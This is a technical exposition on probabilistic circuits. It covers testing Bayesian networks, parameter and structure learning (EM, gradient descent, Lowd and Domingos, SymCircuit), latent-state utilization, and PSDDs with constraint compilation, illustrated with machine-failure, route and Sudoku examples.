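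The same property prevents the circuit from learning some simple functions. Suppose a machine is certain to fail at very low and very high temperatures and never fails in between. A modeler scales the temperature to run from 0 to 1 and enters it as soft evidence on one binary variable. The correct answers are 1 at both ends and 0 at ½, but the circuit's answer at ½ must lie between its answers at 0 and 1. If its answer at ½ is below ½, at least one of the other two is also below ½. Some answer is therefore wrong by at least ½, however much data the modeler collects. The circuit cannot learn S-shaped curves either, because the slope of (ax + b)/(cx + d) cannot first increase and then decrease.

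These limits concern uncertain inputs. If all inputs are 0 or 1, a network in which every input variable is a parent of the query variable can store any answer for each combination of inputs. A sparser graph restricts even these answers. In the machine network, the odds that the machine is new when both parts work, multiplied by the odds when both have failed, always equal the product of the odds in the two cases where only one has failed. The network therefore cannot give a probability above one half that the machine is new when exactly one part has failed and below one half otherwise.

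A modeler can also avoid the temperature problem by changing the input, for example to a variable with the values "cold", "normal" and "hot". Each value then has its own indicator, so the circuit can assign a different risk to each. But the modeler has to know in advance which temperature ranges matter.

### Adding a test

A neural network has no such limits. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). With either function, neural networks are universal approximators, which means that for any continuous function on inputs between 0 and 1 and any permitted error, some large enough network matches the function to within that error on every input.

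Choi and colleagues offer this difference as an explanation for why neural networks have often performed better than Bayesian networks, even though Bayesian networks can include background knowledge and can be trained for a single query in the same way. They also observe that a ReLU consists of two linear functions and a test, x < 0, that chooses between them. Without the test, the network could only represent linear functions. This suggested adding tests to Bayesian networks.

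In the resulting testing Bayesian network, some nodes have two candidate distributions for each state of their parents, and a threshold decides which one applies. Suppose half of all machines are new, and a partly legible label provides soft evidence x that a given machine is new. Since both ages are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of "new" is also x. Let the first part be a testing node with this table:

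| Age | Threshold | Failure rate if the age's posterior reaches the threshold | Failure rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | .6 | .1 | .4 |
| old | .6 | .2 | .2 |

To answer a query, the program first computes the posterior for each age from the label. At x = .8, "new" reaches its threshold, so the failure rate for new machines is .1. The rate for old machines is .2 in any case. These two rates form an ordinary probability table, and the program answers the query with it as usual: .8 × .1 + .2 × .2 = .12. At x = .5, "new" misses its threshold, its failure rate becomes .4, and the answer is .5 × .4 + .5 × .2 = .3. For all x, the probability of a failure is

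- .2 + .2x if x is below .6
- .2 − .1x if x is at least .6

As x increases, the answer rises from .2 to almost .32, drops to .14 and then falls to .1. No ordinary network over the same two variables can produce this curve. The curve might fit data in which refurbished machines have worn labels and fail often, even though the model only distinguishes new from old.

In a network with several testing nodes, the program goes from parents to children, so the tables needed for each posterior are already fixed. A testing node whose parents have k joint states can end up with one of up to 2ᵏ tables. There are finitely many ways to choose all the tables, and each choice gives an ordinary Bayesian network. The inputs therefore divide into finitely many regions, and a joint query is multilinear within each. Choi and colleagues call such a function piecewise multilinear. A conditional query is a quotient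 of two multilinear functions in each region.

### Compiling the tests

A testing arithmetic circuit computes these queries. Besides sums and products, it contains testing units, which take a value and a threshold and output one parameter if the value reaches the threshold and another if it does not. For each testing node, the compiler first uses the part of the network above the node to derive a subcircuit for the joint probability of each parent state and the evidence. The testing unit compares this probability with the threshold multiplied by the sum of these probabilities over all parent states, which avoids a division. In the example, the test is whether .5x ≥ .6 × [.5x + .5(1 − x)]. The outputs of the testing units then replace ordinary table entries, and elimination continues as usual.

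The bound on compilation time and circuit size grows by a factor of at most the number of testing nodes. Evaluation still takes one pass. The number of parameters also increases. One network of four binary variables in the paper has 18 parameters, and turning two of its nodes into testing nodes gives it 30 parameters and 6 thresholds.

The position of the testing nodes also matters. In the original definition, only evidence on a node's ancestors can affect which table it uses, so a testing node with no evidence above it always uses the same table. *Conditional Independence in Testing Bayesian Networks* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) allows some other evidence to affect the choice. It still excludes evidence at or below any testing node whose table is not yet chosen, since interpreting that evidence requires the table.

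### Universal approximation

Choi and colleagues prove that queries on testing Bayesian networks are universal approximators. For a function f of one input that rises from 0 to 1, they construct a network whose query computes a step function approximating f. A root variable with two equally likely values receives the input x as soft evidence, so its posterior is x. The root has N testing nodes as children, and node i switches on with certainty once x reaches the point where f equals i/N. An output node copies one of the N nodes, chosen uniformly at random, so its probability of being on is the share of nodes that are on.

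For f(x) = x² and N = 5, the thresholds are about .45, .63, .77, .89 and 1. At x = .7, two nodes are on and the output is .4, while f(x) is .49. The error is never more than 1/N, so keeping it within ε takes about 1/ε testing nodes.

If f rises and falls, the construction cuts it at its turning points, builds a staircase for each piece and uses further tests to choose the right piece. To handle a second input, it builds one such network for each of N values of that input and selects among them. Each additional input multiplies the size by about N. With ten steps per input, six inputs require on the order of a million testing nodes. Choi and colleagues note that similar constructions for neural networks with one or two hidden layers are also exponential in the number of inputs.

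Under the theorem, a suitable network exists for every continuous function, but it is designed around that function. A staircase contains no knowledge about machines. A graph that an expert draws to represent a real domain may have too few testing nodes for the function in the data, or have them in the wrong places. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this can restrict what the query can learn. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a network built from background knowledge can also approximate the function in the data.

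A testing arithmetic circuit can compute exactly the same function as any ReLU network, with a size proportional to the network's. A testing unit that outputs 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, multiplied by x, gives max(0, x), and the network's weighted sums need only addition and multiplication. But the circuit may need negative parameters and thresholds, which cannot be probabilities, so it need not correspond to any Bayesian network.

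### What the trained circuits learned

Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, cannot adjust a hard threshold. A small change in the tested value usually leaves a testing unit's output the same, and at the threshold the output jumps. For training, Choi and colleagues therefore replaced each test with a gradual transition. The selected table entry is τ θ⁺ + (1 − τ) θ⁻, where θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the two candidates, T is the threshold and

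τ = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ (posterior − T)))

A large γ makes this almost a hard test, while γ = 0 gives a fixed table. They used γ = 16. In the machine example, at x = .5, τ is .17 and the failure rate for new machines is .35 instead of .4. The answers are still probabilities, because a weighted average of two distributions is a distribution. However, they are no longer exactly piecewise multilinear.

The test network had two inputs, x and y, one output and four testing nodes. Choi and colleagues trained it on five functions, using their values on a 32-by-32 grid and minimizing the mean squared error. They trained an ordinary arithmetic circuit the same way.

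| Function | Shape | Ordinary circuit | Testing circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(π(1 − x)(1 − y)) | rises and falls in x when y is small | poor fit | good fit |
| sin(π(2 − x − y)/2) | a ridge across the square | poor fit | good fit |
| ½ exp(−5(x − ½)² − 5(y − ½)²) | a bump in the middle | poor fit | good fit |
| 1/(1 + exp(−32(y − ½))) | a steep S-curve in y | poor fit, nearly a plane | better, but still poor |
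| ½xy(x + y) | rises in both inputs | good fit | good fit |

The first three functions rise and then fall as one input increases, and the fourth is S-shaped. The ordinary circuit's form cannot fit either shape, so more data or longer training would not have helped. The testing circuit's form does not explain its failure on the fourth function, since a hard threshold at ½ would come close to that function almost everywhere. A likely reason is the choice of γ. The target goes from .1 to .9 over about 14 per cent of the input range, but a transition with γ = 16 needs about twice that.

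On two harder functions, one of them a full sine wave in x, the fit improved as the number of testing nodes increased from 4 to 8 to 16. These are small demonstrations on functions with two inputs and no noise. The paper plots the fits without giving error values and doesn't compare them with a neural network of similar size.

### Answers that no longer fit together

Unlike an ordinary compiled circuit, a testing circuit does not derive all its answers from one joint distribution, because new evidence can change its tables. In the machine example, the network gives a failure probability of .1 for a machine that is certainly new, .2 for one that is certainly old, and .3 when the label is uninformative (x = ½). These probabilities cannot come from one joint distribution, because .3 does not lie between .1 and .2.

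Two ways of computing the same conditional probability can also disagree. Without evidence about the age, the selected table gives new machines a failure rate of .4, so dividing the probability of "new and failed" by the probability of "new" under this table gives .2/.5 = .4. Entering "new" as evidence selects a different table, which gives .1. The backward pass also can no longer show what the output would have been under different evidence, because that evidence might have selected another table.

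For fixed evidence, the selected network is an ordinary Bayesian network, so all its answers are consistent with one another. Inconsistencies appear only between answers to queries with different evidence, and they depend on the parameters. If both candidates in every row are equal, the tests have no effect and the answers are coherent. Training can destroy this coherence, so the structure no longer guarantees it. This does no harm in a classifier that always answers the same query from its usual inputs, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to combine answers to several queries.

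D-separation is a rule for determining from a graph which variables are independent once certain others are known. Shen and colleagues prove that d-separation implies independence in testing networks too. For example, the two machine parts are d-separated given the machine's age, so if the age is known for certain, learning the state of one part cannot change the answer about the other, whatever the thresholds and parameters. The new evidence might still change which table is selected somewhere in the network, but only where the table doesn't affect this answer.

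### Recovering from errors in the model

Tests can partly compensate for a wrong graph. Shen and colleagues consider a true model in which A influences B, and both influence C, but the modeler overlooks the arrow from A to C. Suppose A is a machine's age, and B and C are whether its first and second parts fail. After the first part fails, the second fails in 10 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of old ones. In the incomplete model, once the first part is known for certain to have failed, age has no effect on the predicted probability that the second fails, so no parameters can reproduce both rates.

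Shen and colleagues prove that a testing circuit compiled from the incomplete graph can approximate the true function better than an ordinary circuit. If a sensor gives only soft evidence about the first part, the posterior for that part's state still depends on the machine's age, so the age can affect which table the second part uses. But their theorem on d-separation limits this improvement. When the first part is known for certain to have failed, the incomplete graph makes the second part independent of the age in the testing network as well, so the answer is the same for new and old machines.

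Huang and Darwiche (2021), in *On Recovering from Modeling Errors Using Testing Bayesian Networks*, address models that have both missing arrows and missing values, such as "refurbished". They identify a class of networks and queries for which a modeler could recover fully from these errors by choosing the right tables for each piece of evidence. Testing networks only emulate this ideal choice, because they must select tables using posteriors and thresholds. Huang and Darwiche support the approach with theory and experiments, and describe it as promising for certain errors.

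Recovery here means the trained query gives the right outputs for its inputs. Training does not add the missing arrow or value to the graph, and other queries to the same network can remain wrong.

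## Learning parameters inside a fixed structure

The parameters in a real machine network usually come from records of past machines. How hard they are to fit depends mainly on whether the records include every variable.

### Counting complete records

Suppose the owner has complete records of 1,000 machines. Of these, 120 were new, and the first part failed in 15 of the new ones. The usual aim is to find the parameters that give the records the highest probability, which is called maximum likelihood.

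In a deterministic circuit, each complete record has only one complete subcircuit with a non-zero coefficient, so its probability is a single product of weights. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and each row of a probability table gets its own terms. The failure rate θ of the first part in new machines appears only in

15 log θ + 105 log(1 − θ)

The likelihood is highest at θ = 15/120 = .125, the observed share of failures. The best values of the other parameters are also ratios of two counts, so one pass over the data is enough to compute them all.

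Estimates based on small counts can be unreliable. If none of the 120 new machines had failed, the estimate would be 0, and the circuit would assign zero probability to such a failure. A common remedy is to add one imaginary record for each outcome, which gives an estimate of 1/122.

### Hidden variables

Suppose the records leave out the age. For a machine with two failed parts, the circuit then adds two subcircuits, one for each age, and the logarithm of their sum does not split into separate terms. Expectation-maximization (EM) handles this by alternating between two steps. It uses the current parameters to compute how likely each machine is to be new, then counts the machine as partly new and partly old in those proportions.

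Let the starting guess be that half of all machines are new, with failure rates of .1 in new machines and .2 in old ones for both parts:

| Record | Number of machines | Probability that such a machine is new |
|---|---|---|
| both parts fail | 37 | .200 |
| only the first fails | 153 | .360 |
| only the second fails | 153 | .360 |
| neither fails | 657 | .559 |

Multiplying the last two columns and summing the products gives 484.6 new machines, so the share of new machines becomes .485. The same partial counts give failure rates of .129 for new machines and .247 for old ones. After one round, the circuit's overall failure rate for the first part rises from .15 to .19, which matches the records. Its probability of a double failure rises from .025 to .040, compared with .037 in the records.

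A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a setting that is only locally best. In this example, many settings fit equally well because the circuit has five free parameters and the records determine only three numbers. The branch labeled "new" may therefore describe some other group of machines.

In a larger circuit, EM uses the flow of each node, which is the probability, given a record, that a random walk down from the root visits the node. The walk picks one child at every sum node and follows all children of every product node. An upward and a downward pass compute all the flows. EM then sets the new weight of each child to the fraction of the sum node's total flow, over all records, that goes to that child.

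EM works better for some parameters than for others. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) trains the weights of sum nodes with Anemone, a version of EM that processes the data in small batches and limits how far each batch can move the distribution. It trains the input distributions with gradient descent, because applying Anemone to them as well made the log-likelihood fall from −5.37 to −25.30 early in training.

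### Gradient descent

Gradient descent changes all parameters a little at a time, in the direction that most improves the fit. A step taken directly on the weights could make one of them negative or change their total. Programs therefore train unrestricted numbers φ and convert them to weights with a softmax:

wᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

These weights are positive and add up to one for any values of φ. For a single record, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to φᵢ is the flow from the sum node to child i, minus wᵢ times the total flow through the node. In the example with hidden ages, the average derivative for the "new" branch is .485 − .5 = −.015. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the weight of this branch from .5 to .492, whereas EM lowers it to .485 in one round. The derivative is zero exactly where EM leaves the weight unchanged, so the two methods can converge to the same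 weights.

EM multiplies each weight by a factor, so a weight of 0 stays at 0. A softmax can bring a weight close to 0 but never exactly to 0, which matters if the circuit is supposed to rule out some states completely.

### What training leaves intact

These methods cannot break decomposability or smoothness. Both properties depend only on scopes, and training changes only the weights and the parameters of the input distributions. If a weight reaches 0 and a program deletes the edge, the sum node's remaining children still have equal scopes.

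If the inputs are distributions and a softmax sets the weights, every node represents a proper distribution over its scope throughout training. Peharz proves this from the bottom up. Marginals are therefore exact for the current model from initialization onward, even when training goes badly.

### One query or the whole distribution

Fitting the joint distribution prepares a circuit for every query. If only one query matters, such as a machine's age given the state of its parts, one can train the circuit on labeled examples instead. The goal is then to maximize the conditional probability of each label,

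log p(label | inputs) = log p(label, inputs) − log p(inputs)

The last term sums over all labels, so the counting formula no longer applies, even with complete data and a deterministic circuit. Gradient descent still works, because passes through the same circuit compute both terms.

Training for one query can leave the rest of the distribution undetermined. The two settings below give the same probability that a machine is new for every combination of part states:

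| | Original setting | Alternative setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new machines | 1/10 | 1/17 |
| Failure rate of each part, new machines | .1 | .4 |
| Failure rate of each part, old machines | .2 | .6 |
| New, given that both parts fail | 1/37 | 1/37 |
| New, given that exactly one part fails | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| New, given that both parts work | 9/73 | 9/73 |
| First part fails | .19 | .59 |
| New, given only that the first part fails | .053 | .040 |

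No number of labeled examples in which the state of both parts is known can distinguish these settings. But the settings give different answers for the overall failure rate and for a machine whose second part nobody has inspected. The circuit computes these answers exactly under either setting, so nobody can tell from its structure that they were never checked in training.

In his 2020 paper on variable elimination, Darwiche trains circuits in this way. He calls this model-based supervised learning, because the circuit comes from a model that contains background knowledge. He lists "data-independent guarantees on the learned function" among its advantages.

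The theorems in that paper are about elimination, so we can't tell from them which guarantees he means, but some guarantees follow from how compilation works. Whatever the training data, the learned function is a query on some Bayesian network with the given graph, so it is a ratio of two multilinear functions. It also satisfies every independence in the graph and keeps every table entry the modeler fixed. These properties limit which functions training can produce, and if the correct function is not among them, the answers will be wrong even though the guarantees hold.

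### Known dependencies with unknown values

A functional dependency, a particularly strong piece of background knowledge, means that the values of a variable's parents determine its value, so its probability table contains only zeros and ones. Darwiche's method requires as input only the fact that the dependency exists, whereas most compilers need the positions of the zeros.

As an example, suppose a company assigns each machine one of two maintenance plans according to its age, by a rule that the modeler does not know. The states of both parts depend on the plan. Let f be the table for the plan M given the age, and let g and h be the tables for the two parts given the plan. Ordinary elimination multiplies all three tables before it sums out M. Darwiche proves that

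Σ_M f g h = (Σ_M f g) × (Σ_M f h)

He first multiplies by f a second time, which gives each part its own copy of the rule and changes nothing, because 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. For any given age, the same single plan then contributes to both sums, so he can compute them separately. The proof does not depend on which plan it is.

The equation fails if chance is involved. Suppose each new machine is equally likely to receive either plan, and each part fails at a rate of .1 under one plan and .3 under the other. The correct probability that both parts fail in a new machine is .5 × .01 + .5 × .09 = .05, but the right-hand side gives .2 × .2 = .04. So the compiled circuit is correct for every possible rule but not for every possible table.

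With two parts the saving is small, but it grows quickly when many variables depend on the same one. Darwiche tested the method on a model of images that each contain one rectangle. The rectangle's position and size determine which rows and columns it covers, and every pixel depends on its row and column. For 20-by-20-pixel images, the circuit has 224 million entries, about 80 times fewer than the 18 billion for standard elimination. A laptop compiled it in 14 seconds and evaluated it in 0.14 seconds.

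A second model builds the digits of a seven-segment display out of such rectangles. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, standard elimination would need a table of 2¹⁴⁰ entries. The new method's largest table has fewer than a million, and the whole circuit has 95 million. In random networks, the reduction depended on how many variables were functional. With 150 variables and at most six parents each, the largest table shrank from about 2⁶⁶ to 2²¹ entries when 80 per cent of the non-root variables were functional, but only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁵⁴ when 25 per cent were.

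The method also suits machine-learning hardware because it works with ordinary full tables, which tensor libraries process in parallel. On random networks, this made evaluation between 11 and 288 times as fast as computing the same circuit one node at a time. Darwiche also suggests treating tables with probabilities close to 0 and 1 as if they were functional, which would make the circuits approximate, but he had not yet tried this.

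### What the 2020 learning test measured

Darwiche also tested how much the known dependencies help with learning. The circuits had to classify noisy images of 10 by 10 pixels, either as tall or wide rectangles or as digits. In one version he fixed the dependencies, and in the other the circuit had to learn those tables from the examples. The test images of rectangles had up to twice as many flipped pixels as the training images. These are the average accuracies on 1,000 test images:

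| Task | Known dependencies | Parameters | 25 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | fixed | 136 | 82.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| Rectangles | trainable | 4,428 | 53.3% | 62.2% | 88.7% |
| Digits | fixed | 275 | 83.5% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| Digits | trainable | 22,797 | 9.8% | 13.3% | 35.7% |

With 25 examples, the circuits that had to learn the dependencies did about as well as guessing. They were still improving at 1,000 examples, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

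Fixing the dependencies did not make training fully reliable. The rectangle circuit averaged 99.5 per cent with 500 examples but only 98.4 per cent with 1,000, where the standard deviation over 25 runs was 7 points. One run stuck at about 65 per cent and 24 nearly perfect ones would produce that average and spread.

Most of the gap between the two versions comes from correct prior knowledge. Both are circuits trained by gradient descent, but the modeler built more knowledge into the first. For the rectangles, each of the ten row variables has a table of 200 entries, covering ten positions, ten heights and two outcomes. The ten column variables and the label have tables of the same size, which makes 4,200 entries that the first version did not have to learn. Darwiche also fixed other parameters at zero, such as those for rectangles that would extend beyond the image. This knowledge was certain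 to be correct because the images came from the process that the model describes.

Another effect may have widened the gap for the digits. Without the new method, elimination would need a table of about 2⁶¹ entries even for these small images, so the trainable circuit probably used the method too. But the method is valid only while the tables contain zeros and ones. During training, their entries lie in between, so the circuit no longer computes its own network's answers.

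The circuit itself makes training with exact answers feasible, since nobody could train the digit model with tables of 2⁶¹ entries. To find out whether a circuit uses the same knowledge better than another kind of model, one would have to compare it with, for example, a neural network whose design includes the same facts about rectangles.

### Learning the structure as well

A modeler without a trusted graph can learn the structure from data and still keep exact inference. Lowd and Domingos (2008), in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits*, do this by making large circuits pay for their size. They look for the circuit with the highest score

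log-likelihood − kₑ × (number of edges) − kₚ × (number of parameters)

Two changes to a Bayesian network can improve the likelihood equally but slow inference by very different amounts. With the penalty on edges, the change that slows inference less scores higher.

The algorithm starts with all variables independent. For the age and the first part, this gives

[θ(a₁) λ(a₁) + θ(a₂) λ(a₂)] × [θ(b₁) λ(b₁) + θ(b₂) λ(b₂)]

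At each step the algorithm considers "splits", which make one distribution depend on a further variable, and applies the one that raises the score most. Suppose it splits the failure rate by age. It makes one copy of the affected nodes for each age and adds the copies, which produces the familiar machine circuit. If it instead replaced θ(b₁) with λ(a₁) θ(b₁|a₁) + λ(a₂) θ(b₁|a₂), and θ(b₂) likewise, age would appear in both factors. The circuit would then no longer be decomposable, and it would again give .3 instead of .19 for a failure of the first part. Lowd and Domingos prove that the algorithm's circuit is decomposable, smooth and deterministic after every split. Its parameters therefore still come from counts, which they combine with a uniform prior.

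They compared the faster of their two versions with WinMine, a program that learns Bayesian networks without considering how much computation inference takes. They answered queries on WinMine's networks with Gibbs sampling, which estimates probabilities from random samples, because the networks were too large for exact inference.

| Data | Variables | Log-likelihood, circuit | Log-likelihood, WinMine | Time per query, circuit | Time per query, Gibbs sampling |
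|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup (visits to a shop's website) | 65 | −2.16 | −2.16 | .20 s | 1.5 s to 19 min |
| MSWeb (visits to Microsoft's website) | 294 | −9.85 | −9.69 | .12 s | 1.9 s to 26 min |
| EachMovie (which films people rated) | 500 | −54.9 | −53.7 | .16 s | 7.2 s to 65 min |

WinMine's models fit slightly better, but the circuits gave more accurate answers than even the slowest sampling runs, except when a query involved very few variables. A model that fits slightly worse but allows exact inference can therefore be more useful than a better one that needs approximate inference. The circuit for MSWeb has only 256,000 edges despite a treewidth of about 127, because many of its dependencies hold only in certain contexts. Training the circuits took between 3 and 22 hours, compared with a few minutes for WinMine.

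Like most structure learners, this algorithm is greedy and never undoes a split. Ju's SymCircuit instead trains a Transformer to generate whole circuits as sequences of symbols. A grammar tracks which variables each unfinished node must still cover, and any symbol that would violate decomposability or smoothness gets probability zero. Every circuit the Transformer generates is therefore valid, even before training. The Transformer first learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN, a greedy method from 2013. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for circuits that fit the data well after their parameters are trained.

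So far, SymCircuit has not beaten the greedy method, LearnSPN. On NLTCS, a survey dataset with 16 variables, it reached an average log-likelihood of −6.105, compared with −6.093 for LearnSPN. On a dataset of plants with 69 variables, it reached −15.77 after a short training run, compared with about −12.98 for LearnSPN. Ju calls the plants result preliminary. He also notes that the grammar allows sum nodes only two or three children, which may explain the gap on NLTCS.

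### Capacity that training leaves unused

Adding hidden states to a circuit lets it represent more distributions, but training may not use them. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured this on image crops of 16 by 16 pixels. Their circuits arrange hidden variables in a tree and attach one observed variable to each. Cutting the tree at a hidden variable divides the observed variables into two groups that depend on each other only through that hidden variable.

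They measure dependence by mutual information, the number of bits of information that one group provides about the other, which is 0 if the groups are independent. A hidden variable with h states can carry at most log₂ h bits, so each doubling of h raises this limit by one bit. But between 16 and 2,048 states, the mutual information in the trained circuits rose by an average of only 0.23 bits per doubling. At 2,048 states it was 3.62 bits, while the limit was 11. A separate estimate with neural networks put the mutual information in the images themselves at 8.37 bits or more on average.

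One possible cause is the starting point. Suppose EM starts with equal weights on the machine circuit's hidden ages and a failure rate of .15 in both branches. Every record is then equally likely to come from either branch, so both branches receive the same partial counts and both rates move to .19. The rates remain identical in every later round, so the circuit keeps assigning a double failure a probability of .19² = .0361, although its frequency in the records is .037. Shao and Liu prove that neither EM nor gradient descent can separate hidden states that start out identical if the method treats them all alike.

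Random starting values break this symmetry, but the hidden states settle into distinct roles only gradually. In a circuit with 256 states per hidden variable, Shao and Liu tracked how many states of one variable were plausible for each image. The typical number, computed from entropy, fell from about 23 to 3.4 within the first 50 updates, less than one pass through the data. These early assignments were unstable. Only 23 per cent of images had the same most probable state at updates 50 and 400, compared with 48 per cent at updates 400 and 800.

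Much better parameters may not exist for the same tree, despite the unused capacity. A circuit can reach the limit of log₂ h only if each group of pixels reveals the hidden state on its own, which may not be true of real images. But Shao and Liu found better parameters by choosing among several random starts after two passes through the data. They preferred starts that already assigned each image mostly to a few states, and different images to different states. Together with a better choice of tree, this raised the log-likelihood by 8.7 to 11.6 nats per image, depending on the number of states. Doubling the states from 512 to 1,024 without these choices raised it by 12.7 nats.

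## Constraints that hold for every parameter setting

A zero that a compiler builds into a circuit stays there through all later training, which is a defect if the zero came from a wrong table entry. If it came from a rule that certainly holds, it gives the strongest guarantee that structure can offer, because every assignment that breaks the rule has probability zero whatever the parameters are.

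A probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD) enforces its constraints for every parameter setting. *Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for problems such as learning which cars customers order when some combinations of options are impossible. Zeros in a Bayesian network's tables can express some of these constraints, but a fixed graph cannot accommodate all of them. Adding structure for the rest usually makes the network so densely connected that exact inference becomes too slow.

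### From a constraint to a circuit

Suppose a company has three workshops, and the variables X, Y and Z record whether a machine is in the first, second or third. The machine must be in one workshop and can't be in two at once, so exactly one variable must be true. Three of the eight assignments satisfy this constraint.

A compiler turns the constraint into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a type of logical circuit that Darwiche introduced in 2011. Every SDD follows a vtree. The one used here separates X from Y and Z, and then Y from Z. At each branching point, the SDD distinguishes several cases for the variables on the left and states what must hold for the variables on the right in each case. Kisa and colleagues call the cases "primes" and the matching conditions "subs". For any values of the variables on the left, exactly one prime is true. With ¬ for "not", the workshop constraint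 becomes

(X and [neither Y nor Z]) or (¬X and [exactly one of Y and Z])

The same step applies to the two brackets:

- neither Y nor Z: (Y and false) or (¬Y and ¬Z)
- exactly one of Y and Z: (Y and ¬Z) or (¬Y and Z)

"False" means that nothing on the right can satisfy the condition. Each prime in this example concerns a single variable, but in larger SDDs a prime can be a formula over several variables, such as "exactly two of these five variables are true".

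To obtain a PSDD, one gives each "or" a probability distribution over its primes, with 0 for any prime whose sub is false. Let α be the probability that the machine is in the first workshop, and β the probability that it is in the second if it is not in the first. With λ(x) as the indicator for X being true and λ(¬x) for X being false, the circuit is

α λ(x) λ(¬y) λ(¬z) + (1 − α) λ(¬x) [β λ(y) λ(¬z) + (1 − β) λ(¬y) λ(z)]

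### Why every violation has probability zero

Two settings of α and β give very different distributions but the same zeros:

| Location of the machine | α = .5, β = .6 | α = .1, β = .9 |
|---|---|---|
| first workshop only | .5 | .1 |
| second workshop only | .3 | .81 |
| third workshop only | .2 | .09 |
| none, or more than one (five assignments) | 0 | 0 |

The circuit has three complete subcircuits, one for each valid location. Any invalid assignment sets at least one indicator in each subcircuit to 0, so the output is 0 for all values of α and β. For example, if the machine were in both the first and the second workshop, λ(¬y) would be 0 in the first subcircuit and λ(¬x) would be 0 in the other two.

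The general proof works down the vtree and does not depend on the weights. For an assignment that violates the constraint, exactly one prime is true at the top branching point, so only that prime's product can be positive. Because the assignment violates the constraint, its values for the variables on the right must violate that prime's sub. The same argument then applies to the sub, and so on down to an input that equals 0.

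Kisa and colleagues also prove the converse, that every valid assignment has a positive probability, but this depends on the parameters because it requires all weights to be positive except those for primes with a false sub. With α = 1, for instance, the second and third workshops also have probability zero. In their experiments, Kisa and colleagues avoided such zeros by adding a small imaginary count for each valid assignment, with the counts adding up to one record.

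### Routes on a map

In his survey, Darwiche lists rankings, game plays and routes among the objects that researchers have modeled with PSDDs. For routes, with one variable per road segment as before, consider a small map with five segments:

- A leads from the start to the museum, and B from the museum to the destination.
- C leads from the start to the station, and D from the station to the destination.
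- E connects the museum and the station.

Only four of the 32 assignments are routes from start to destination that visit no place twice: A–B, C–D, A–E–D and C–E–B. A compiler builds this rule into an SDD, whose parameters are then learned from recorded trips. For complete records, the best parameters are ratios of counts, as in other deterministic circuits. An EM algorithm can learn from incomplete records, including those that give only a logical condition, such as "the trip passed through the station".

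Suppose route A–B has probability .5, C–D has .3, A–E–D has .15, and a fourth route, which also uses B, has .05. The MPE query returns A–B. Among drivers who do not use B, two thirds take C–D (.3/.45) and one third take A–E–D. Each answer is a connected route, whereas a model that predicts each segment separately could return A and D with a gap between them. If the city closes B, the share of drivers taking C–D may still differ from two thirds, because drivers who used to take B may not choose like those who already avoided it.

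### What the constraint leaves open

In the workshop example, α and β can produce any distribution over the three valid locations, so the structure does not determine which is most likely. The structure of a larger PSDD can also restrict the probabilities of valid outcomes in ways the constraint does not require.

Kisa and colleagues give an example using the course choices of 100 students. Students must take Logic or Probability, Artificial Intelligence (AI) requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires AI or Logic. These rules allow 9 of the 16 combinations. The vtree separates Logic and Knowledge Representation from Probability and AI. In the resulting PSDD, Knowledge Representation is independent of the other two courses for students who take Logic.

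The data do not quite fit this independence. Thirty students took Logic. Of the 24 who also took Knowledge Representation, 13 (54 per cent) skipped Probability. Of the 6 who did not take Knowledge Representation, 5 (83 per cent) skipped Probability. The PSDD gives both groups the same probability of skipping it, 60 per cent. It also gives a probability of 0.6 per cent to a valid combination that none of the 100 students chose.

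A different structure can remove such side effects. Kisa and colleagues prove that, for any vtree, every distribution has a PSDD, provided the underlying SDD may contain logically redundant nodes. *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck, 2017) presents an algorithm that learns the structure from data while respecting the constraint. The algorithm gave the best likelihoods reported until then on six datasets.

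Training cannot correct a wrong constraint, just as it could not correct the wrong zero in the simplified machine circuit. Suppose a truck sometimes moves machines between workshops, so X, Y and Z are all false while a machine is on the truck. If someone reports that this machine is in neither the first nor the second workshop, the circuit assigns probability 1 to it being in the third.

Another experiment by Kisa and colleagues shows that the effect of a constraint depends heavily on its source. For each of twenty standard datasets, they compiled a PSDD that ruled out every example not in the data. On a collection of newsgroup texts with 910 variables, the PSDD reached an average log-likelihood of −18.91 on the test examples, compared with −156.77 for the best of four other methods. But the list of possible examples included the test examples, so the PSDD contained information that the other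 models lacked. If the list had come only from the training examples, any test text missing from it would have had probability zero and made the average minus infinity. Kisa and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment departs from usual practice and present it as a sign of how much correct constraints could help.

### The cost of compiling a constraint

Some constraints compile into small circuits. The circuit for "exactly one of n variables is true" grows in proportion to n, because the compiler can go through the variables in order and track only whether a true one has already occurred. Other constraints have no small SDD for any vtree, and even when a small SDD exists, it may be hard to find. A single pass through an SDD is enough to determine whether its constraint has a solution, so a compiler that was fast for all constraints could solve NP-complete problems quickly.

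Sudoku shows that a short set of rules can be hard to compile. A 9-by-9 board has 9⁸¹ possible fillings, about 2 × 10⁷⁷, of which 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid. The rules consist of only 810 statements, each requiring two particular cells to differ. Yet *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports no known exact compiler that can produce a manageable circuit for them in reasonable time. Each statement has a tiny circuit, but the product of these circuits can be exponentially large.

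Many methods therefore approximate, most simply by treating the statements as independent. If every cell contains a random digit, each statement holds with probability 8/9, and multiplying the 810 probabilities gives a valid board a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴². The correct probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶, so the approximation is too high by a factor of about a hundred trillion.

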